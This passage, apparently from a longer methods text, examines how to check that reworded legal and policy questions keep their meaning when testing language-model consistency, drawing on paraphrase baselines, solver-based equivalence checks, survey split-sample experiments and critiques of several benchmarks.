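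A test with only single rewrites would have made all three models look excellent. Bao and Fu describe the results without the essential rule as near chance, but guessing would give 50%. A model that repeated its old answers would score 25%, because the edit reversed three out of four of them. The zero scores also fit the explanation that the models repeated old answers. The models seem to have learned which answers usually followed such examples without checking whether the rules still supported them. The models are tiny by current standards and had very little training data, so the percentages do not apply to today's chatbots.

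Equivalence is easy to guarantee here because "green" and "cold" mean nothing beyond what the rules state. Statutes are harder to transform this way. "A driver under 18 must display a sticker" imposes a duty that people can break. Someone who treats it as a fact and contraposes it gets "a driver who does not display a sticker is not under 18", which is false whenever a young driver ignores the law. A statute may also have an exception in another section, or a term that a court has defined. Even a valid transformation can move the burden of proof, as it could in Snell's landscaping policy.

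### The baseline for a control edit

Some control edits change a fact that should not affect the answer. For example, a tester might change a claimant's gender to see whether a model is biased. If some answers change, she cannot yet conclude that gender was the cause, because the edit also changed the wording.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used 919 medical exam questions to demonstrate the problem. When they changed the patient's gender, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance.

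One recommendation is to compare each control edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because heavier paraphrasing changes more of a model's decisions. In one task, a small Llama model changed its decision on 6% of cases after light paraphrasing and 14% after heavy paraphrasing. A one-word control edit would look harmless next to a paraphrase that rewrote half the case, simply because it changed less text.

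Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier medical study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and none of those 5 involved gender. Comparing the edits only with repeats of the same prompt would have been misleading. The edit had a larger effect than repetition in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing.

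An edit that should reverse the answer is easier to interpret. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, one model changed its answer in 87% of cases and another in 96%. A tester who changes a deadline from 30 days to 60 should look for similarly high rates.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that faulty paraphrases raise the baseline, which is the share of answers that change under paraphrasing alone. This can make a model look less consistent and less biased than it is. In the worked example of the inflation formula, faulty pairs raised the baseline from a true rate of 5% to 10.5%. If changing the claimant's gender altered 10% of answers, that would be twice the true rate but no higher than the inflated baseline.

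Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But it lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. Few answers changed because the model usually favored one answer strongly. The same bias could change many more answers in a legal test with more evenly balanced cases.

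### Comparing two wordings as code

Control edits test the model, but someone still has to check that the ordinary rewordings keep the original meaning. One way is to translate both versions of a rule into logic or computer code, run the same cases through each, and look for cases where the results differ.

Suppose a benefits rule reads, "The grant is payable to residents who are over 65 and to residents who earn under $20,000." Two candidate rewordings are:

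- **"Or" version:** "The grant is payable to residents who are over 65 or earn under $20,000."
- **"And" version:** "The grant is payable to residents who are over 65 and earn under $20,000."

If A means "over 65" and L means "earns under $20,000", the original and the "or" version both become A ∨ L, where ∨ means "or". The "and" version becomes A ∧ L, where ∧ means "and". Four residents cover all the combinations of A and L.

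| Resident | Age | Earnings | Original | "Or" version | "And" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | $15,000 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Ben | 70 | $40,000 | Grant | Grant | No grant |
| Cara | 40 | $15,000 | Grant | Grant | No grant |
| Dev | 40 | $40,000 | No grant | No grant | No grant |

The original law uses "and" to join two groups of people. Replacing "and" with "or" kept the law the same, but the rewording that kept "and" changed it by requiring one person to meet two conditions. A reviewer who checked only whether "and" was still there would reject the correct rewording and accept the wrong one.

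With n yes-or-no conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten conditions already give 1,024. A solver can search them automatically. This is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. If f and f′ are the two encoded rules, the tester asks it for a case x such that

f(x) ≠ f′(x)

If no such x exists, the two encodings agree on every case that their terms can describe. A solver can also find differences that sample cases would probably miss. For example, "under $20,000" and "up to $20,000" differ only for someone who earns exactly $20,000.

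When the solver finds a difference, it returns an example that a lawyer can read, such as Ben's case. The example also shows which items the change would spoil. An item about Ana has the same answer under all three wordings, but the answer to an item about Ben depends on the wording.

### Where translation fails

The solver compares the encodings, so it can be only as reliable as the translation from English. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models translate tax cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. It used SARA, a collection of US tax provisions and invented cases. People had already encoded the rules, so the models had to translate only the facts, and Prolog then worked out the answer. The researchers also asked the models to answer directly.

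The new versions of the items change figures in the rules, figures in the cases, or only the wording of the facts. GPT-5's results on the yes-or-no questions are typical of the stronger models.

| Type of question | What changed | Direct answer | Through Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, such as who counts as a dependent | Nothing | 90% | 81% |
| | Wording of the facts | 90% | 82% |
| Numerical | Nothing | 98% | 95% |
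| | Figures in the rules | 85% | 95% |
| | Figures in the case | 85% | 95% |
| | Figures in both | 73% | 95% |

When GPT-5 answered directly, it did well on cases with new wording but badly on cases with new figures. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of this drop to models having seen SARA in training. But the false claims they wrote for the cases with new figures missed the correct tax by only about 1% to 5%, which may make them harder to reject than the false claims in the original data.

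Translation worked worst on conceptual questions. Across 12 models, accuracy on the original conceptual items was 76% to 81% through Prolog and 83% to 92% with direct answers. One likely difficulty is that the hand-coded rules depend on conventions that are not obvious from the English. If Alice employs Bob, for example, the program has to list Bob as the "agent" of the work and Alice as the "patient". If a model reverses them, Prolog applies the tax rules to the wrong facts without detecting the error.

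A worked example in Chen and colleagues' paper contains a similar failure. Police arrested a man for selling two grams of methamphetamine, and he confessed. The case description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but LexGuard's language models recorded a voluntary surrender and previous convictions. The solver then confirmed that the provision on repeat offenders applied because of an earlier prison sentence, which does not appear in the description.

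Translating the rules as well adds more errors. Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite results from Jurayj and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-5 write programs to calculate the tax due. 2% of the answers were wrong with hand-coded rules, compared with 13% without them. In both conditions the system often gave no answer.

An equivalence check needs a correct translation of each wording. If each translation is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one will be wrong for 36% of pairs with the same meaning (1 − 0.8²), and many of those pairs would appear to differ. At 98% accuracy, the share with an error falls to about 4%. The translator can also make the same mistake with both wordings and hide a real difference. As with back-translation, a mismatch is a reason to reread the pair, not proof that the rewording is faulty.

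Formal encodings are more dependable for making control edits. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the same figures in the English text and the Prolog program, then ran the program to get the new correct answer. They edited only numbers to keep the two versions aligned, and they checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand. A tester can produce thousands of items this way without asking a lawyer to solve each one.

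Replacing words safely is harder, even with detailed instructions. To test whether models had memorised SARA, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace a few words in each item with synonyms. Their prompt told it not to change dates, amounts, section numbers, names, negations, words such as "shall", or legal terms of art. But the prompt's list of safe substitutions allowed "had no income" to become "earned no income". In tax law, earned income usually means pay for work, so a person who earned no income may still have received interest or dividends.

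### Choosing a meaning before encoding it

Critics of formal encoding can object that it assumes what it is supposed to establish. To turn a sentence into code, the encoder must already have decided what it means. If a grant goes to "residents who are over 65 and disabled or on a low income", the encoder has to choose between two readings:

- (over 65 ∧ disabled) ∨ low income
- over 65 ∧ (disabled ∨ low income)

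A 40-year-old on a low income qualifies under the top reading but not the bottom one. If the original and the rewording are equally ambiguous, but one encoder chooses the top reading for the original and another chooses the bottom reading for the rewording, the solver will report a difference that comes from the encoders. If only the original is ambiguous and both encoders choose the same reading, the solver will report no difference, even though the rewording has removed the ambiguity.

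Encoders can disagree even when the grammar is clear. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a rule that bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but does not defeat its purpose. An encoder who follows the text would write "wears shoes", while one who follows the purpose might write "brings in dirt". Both encodings would rule out muddy boots, so a few obvious test cases would not reveal the disagreement.

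The objection is strongest when the tester encodes only one reading. She can instead ask lawyers to list every defensible reading of each wording, encode them all, and compare the two sets. The wordings are equivalent if every reading of either one matches a reading of the other. This is close to the test of answer equivalence, A(q) = A(q′), but it covers every case that the encoding can describe. The lawyers still have to interpret the text, because the solver only works out the consequences of their interpretations.

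Open terms remain a problem even with a full list of readings. If a landlord must make repairs "within a reasonable time", what counts as reasonable depends on the damage, the season, the availability of parts and other facts that nobody can list in advance. An encoder who writes "within 14 days" has decided something the statute left open. She can instead treat "reasonable" as a single condition with no further definition. The solver can then check the rest of the rule, such as who must make the repairs and after what notice. But if the rewording replaces "within a reasonable time" with "promptly", the solver will treat the two as unrelated conditions unless the encoder specifies that they mean the same thing, which assumes what the tester wanted to check.

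Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in LexGuard, which covers statutory rules but not case law or open-textured standards, and cannot fully represent deliberately ambiguous provisions. Formal comparison therefore suits deadlines, thresholds, lists of conditions and explicit exceptions. If a rule also contains an open term, the tester can keep that term word for word in both versions and encode the rest.

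## Rewording policy questions

A tester can encode a statutory deadline as logic, but a question such as "Should college be free?" has no conditions to encode. A court can decide what "landscaping" means in an insurance policy, but nobody has the authority to rule that free college is the correct answer, or that two wordings ask the same question. The tester can still check that both wordings keep the same actor, scope, strength and implied alternative. She can also test whether people answer both wordings alike, though the results of the two checks sometimes conflict.

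### Split-sample experiments

Survey researchers test a question's wording by dividing a sample at random and asking each half a different version. Since the halves differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. According to CBS News, 75% would not allow the speeches, but 54% would forbid them. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* describes three similar experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in the mid-1970s. Between 44% and 48% of Americans would not allow a communist to give a speech, while about half as many would forbid it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, cite an international project that found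 the same wording effect in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages.

Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, has used both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in versions of a question about whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount. In the mid-1980s, roughly a quarter of those asked about "welfare" said too little, compared with more than 60% of those asked about "assistance to the poor".

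A split sample does not show how many individuals would change their answers, because nobody answers both versions. If shares p and q oppose the speeches under the two wordings, the share of people who would give conflicting answers lies between

|p − q| and min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

For Rugg's figures, the share of people who would change their answer with the wording is between 21% and 71%. Equal shares do not prove that two wordings are equivalent. If each half of the sample splits evenly, anywhere from nobody to everybody could change their answer. Small samples can also hide an effect. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the gap between the halves is about 6 percentage points.

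Survey organisations also use such experiments to test a new wording before they adopt it. In early 2019 NORC, which runs the GSS, compared the term "Muslim clergyman" with "Islamic cleric" and "Islamic religious leader" to help it plan the 2020 questionnaire. Brislin tested a translated questionnaire in a similar way, by giving the two language versions to comparable groups.

### Inconsistent people or different questions?

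Brookings treats forbidding a speech and not allowing it as the same thing, and finds no sensible way to decide which result is the public's true opinion. On that view, people who answer the two questions differently are inconsistent. Rugg's explanation, quoted in the Macmillan textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". This could mean that people are inattentive and miss the same threat in the other wording, or that "forbid" describes a stronger act, so they are answering a different question.

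The figures give some support to the second reading. Assuming the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 21% of Rugg's respondents would have said "no" to both questions. That is a coherent position for someone who wants the government neither to approve such speeches nor to punish them. The two questions then differ in strength and in what happens by default. A general habit of saying "yes" cannot explain the gap, because it would increase "yes" answers to both questions, which would push the gap the other way.

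In a legal text, swapping "forbidden" and "not allowed" would usually be harmless. For example, a park rule excludes dogs whether the wording is "dogs are forbidden" or "dogs are not allowed."

"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" differ more clearly in content. "Welfare" brings to mind particular government programmes and their reputation, while "assistance to the poor" names the beneficiaries and could include job training or school meals. Someone who thinks existing programmes waste money can want less spending on welfare and more help for the poor. The pair therefore fails the standard of answer equivalence, although some respondents may have reacted only to an unpopular word, and the percentages cannot distinguish them from respondents who saw a difference in content.

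Two versions of a question that Schuman and Presser tested in 1974 differ less obviously in content. One asked whether someone who opposes all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in the respondent's community, and the other asked whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Adding "the freedom" raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber and colleagues, who consider the two versions identical in information and in the decision they ask for, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries, including the United Kingdom. They conclude that the word sways people only where freedom is an especially prominent national value. Translation cannot explain why the British and American results differed, since both questions were in English.

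A tester might accept this pair after trying it on British respondents but reject it after trying it on Americans. People's responses can therefore show whether two wordings are equivalent only for the population tested, so the tester has to decide whose reactions matter for her purpose.

### How ValueConsistency checked its rewordings

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) introduces ValueConsistency, a set of about 8,000 questions, counting translations separately. The questions cover more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, including controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

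GPT-4 wrote the topics, questions and rewordings. Its instructions were to rephrase each question "so that it asks the same thing", without favouring either side. It also had to keep the answer options the same, so that anyone who would say "yes" to the original would say "yes" to the rewording.

The researchers then read all the English rewordings themselves. They removed three of 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had changed subtly, and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. One problem they found was that asking whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is different from asking whether it is "the government's responsibility" to offer one. A person can favour such a policy without thinking that the government owes it to anyone.

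Some rewordings that were kept and published as examples have similar problems. One original question asks whether healthcare systems should have to cover medical care specific to transgender people, while a rewording asks whether it is "necessary" to mandate that coverage. Someone might support the requirement but think it unnecessary because most insurers already comply. Another set asks whether businesses should have the right to refuse service to LGBTQ+ people on religious grounds, but one version begins "Can businesses refuse service", which a reader could take as a question about current law. Both sets come from the topics with the most consistent answers, so consistent answers do not show that the rewordings kept their meaning.

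Outside annotators checked the other three languages and were much less satisfied. Moore and colleagues asked them whether all versions of a question meant the same thing, and they said yes for 389 of 562 sets (69%). The researchers report that this is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but beating chance is a weak standard for a consistency test. If each set contained an original and four rewordings, and faults were independent, a 31% rejection rate would mean that about 9% of the rewordings were faulty. The annotators probably rejected some sets by mistake. No outsider checked the English sets, so nobody knows whether English speakers would have been equally critical.

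Moore and colleagues found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent across rewordings as 81 human participants, or more so. Their measure compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer under each wording. The score is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between two answers. People answered only yes or no, which the measure treats as certainty. A person who wavered between 55% and 45% could therefore score as completely inconsistent, while a model with the same small shift would score close to 0. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency.

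### A fixed list of exclusions

*Artificial Societies Benchmark*, by Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), reuses the English questions and human answers from ValueConsistency. The benchmark, funded by the company Artificial Societies, tests whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. It uses 108 pairs of original and reworded questions on 27 topics.

Before seeing any model results, the researchers drew up a fixed list of wording changes to exclude. The list covered changes in scope, such as "everyone" in place of "citizens", and in strength, such as "necessary" in place of "should". A script applied the list and kept 89 pairs.

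The researchers stress that this is a rule-based screen, not an independent human rating of equivalence. A list catches only the changes its writers thought of, and it may reject harmless ones. For example, swapping "everyone" and "citizens" could leave the right answer unchanged in a question about national parks but not in one about voting. The screen removed 18% of the pairs, while Moore and colleagues' reading had removed less than 1% of the wordings. The two teams seem to have applied very different standards to the same material, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many rewordings are faulty.

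On the 89 pairs that remained, people gave matching answers about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, always did. Chidichimo and colleagues also scored all 108 pairs to see whether the exclusions mattered, but do not give the result in their paper. If every pair counted equally, human agreement across all 108 would lie between 70% and 88%, and the eight models' agreement between 82% and 100%, depending on how often answers changed on the 19 excluded pairs.

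The perfect scores may also overstate how consistent the models are. Each model received all five versions of a question together and answered them in a single list, so it could recognize that they were similar and repeat its answer. It might be less consistent if it received each version in a separate conversation. Human participants also answered all five versions in one survey, and some may have noticed the repetition and tried to be consistent.

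Neighbouring questions can strongly affect people's answers. Silber and colleagues recount a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the country. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. To measure the effect of wording alone, a tester should ask each version separately.

### Two hundred opinion questions

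*Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026), presented in March at the WASSA workshop on subjectivity and sentiment, uses a smaller set of 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work culture and education. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and five rewordings of each.

The paper calls the rewordings "human-validated", which means that one of the two authors checked them for changes in intent, framing and the decision being asked for, and corrected or regenerated any faulty ones. About 7% needed minor adjustments. Because only one person checked them, there is no measure of agreement between readers and no estimate of how many faults that person missed.

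The paper's sample set suggests that some rewordings that change the meaning remained. The original asks whether higher education "should be provided at no cost to students", and all five rewordings change that question.

| Key words in the rewording | What changed | Who might answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| "governments eliminate tuition fees" | Adds an actor and narrows the cost to tuition | Someone who also wants free housing and books, or who wants universities to pay |
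| "free for everyone" | Makes the scope explicit | Someone who would charge foreign students |
| "fair to make university education accessible without financial burden" | Asks about fairness, and about burden instead of price | Someone who thinks it would be fair but unaffordable |
| "publicly funded college education for all citizens" | Limits the scope to citizens and drops "no cost" | Someone who supports public funding alongside modest fees |
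| "have the right to attend university without paying" | Turns a policy into an entitlement | Someone who favours free tuition but not a right to it |

Many people would still answer all six questions the same way. But answering "yes" to most of them and "no" to the one about rights would be defensible, and the test would count those answers as inconsistent.

Alhetelah and Ahmad asked five models that are now old the questions at a temperature of zero, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. Their consistency rate is the share of answers to a question's rewordings that match the most common answer for that question. They also report Cohen's kappa for the agreement between answers to the original and reworded questions.

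| Model | Consistency rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | about 91% | 0.638 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% to 91% | 0.642 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 90% | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 70B | lower | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | lower | 0.307 |

A consistency rate of 91% means that between 12% and 18% of answer pairs disagree, depending on how the five answers split.

The low kappas for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 suggest that these models gave one answer most of the time. For example, if GPT-3.5's answers to the originals and rewordings matched in 85% of cases, a kappa of 0.31 would imply a 78% match rate by chance. A model that answers "yes" to seven questions in eight would have that chance rate. The two models also agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts, which fits this explanation.

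The study did not measure how often answers change when the same wording is repeated. Alhetelah and Ahmad relied on a temperature of zero to remove chance variation, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results on legal questions show that this is not enough. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be due to chance, and some may come from rewordings like those in the sample.

### When people change their answers too

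If people also respond differently to the two wordings, a tester could conclude either that the pair is faulty or that the model is inconsistent in the same way people are.

The argument for calling the pair faulty is that policy questions don't define their terms, so ordinary use is the best guide to what the words mean. Thousands of people shift their answers in the same direction between "forbid" and "not allow", and it is more plausible that the two wordings differ in meaning than that all of these people misread one of them. On this view, a model whose answers shift in the same way interprets the question as people do.

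However, people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the content. In one personality survey used by Chidichimo and colleagues, people gave the same answer to an identically worded item only about 73% of the time. In another study, people said how far they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% reported less belief at some point as agreement rose, which is hard to justify. No model did this. If testers discarded every pair of wordings that shifted people's answers, they would lose many of the wordings that expose a model's susceptibility to loaded language. That susceptibility matters to an official who uses a model to assess a proposal, even if the same slogan also sways voters.

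The purpose of the test settles part of this dispute. Chidichimo and colleagues want models to imitate survey respondents, so they count a model as wrong if it is more consistent than people. They also include an experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which they classify as a change to the survey rather than a paraphrase, and they want models to reproduce its effect on people. Matching human inconsistency is not a goal for a model that gives advice, so the tester needs wordings with the same content.

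Human agreement on ValueConsistency was 85%, and the remaining 15% could come from faulty rewordings, sensitivity to phrasing or carelessness. The cause is unclear because neither team reports how often the same participants agreed when the wording stayed the same.

Asking people for their reasons would help. After someone has answered both wordings, a tester can show her the two side by side and ask whether she wants to change either answer. If she keeps both and explains that she supports help for the poor but distrusts welfare programmes, she has identified a difference in content. If she sees no difference and changes one, the phrasing probably misled her. Combining these explanations with expert review gives four possible cases.

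| | People answer alike | People answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| **No difference in content found** | Treat the pair as sound. | Keep it, but report the results separately. Example: adding "the freedom" for Americans. |
| **Difference in content found** | Reject it, because another group or a model may react to the difference. | Reject it. Example: "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". |

"Forbid" and "not allow" could go in either row of the right-hand column, depending on whether the reviewers accept that "forbid" describes a stronger act. People's answers are least informative on one-sided questions. Nearly everyone may support laws against discrimination however the question is worded, so matching answers there are weak evidence that two wordings mean the same thing.

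Cost also limits how much a tester can use human responses to check wordings. To measure the gap between two wordings to within 5 percentage points, she needs about 770 people for each wording. Testing all 1,200 of Alhetelah and Ahmad's questions this way would take more than 900,000 answers. As with expert review, she can limit the tests to a random sample and to wordings used in many items. If she checks only the pairs on which the model changed its answer, she will remove faulty rewordings that make the model look inconsistent but leave those that make it look consistent.
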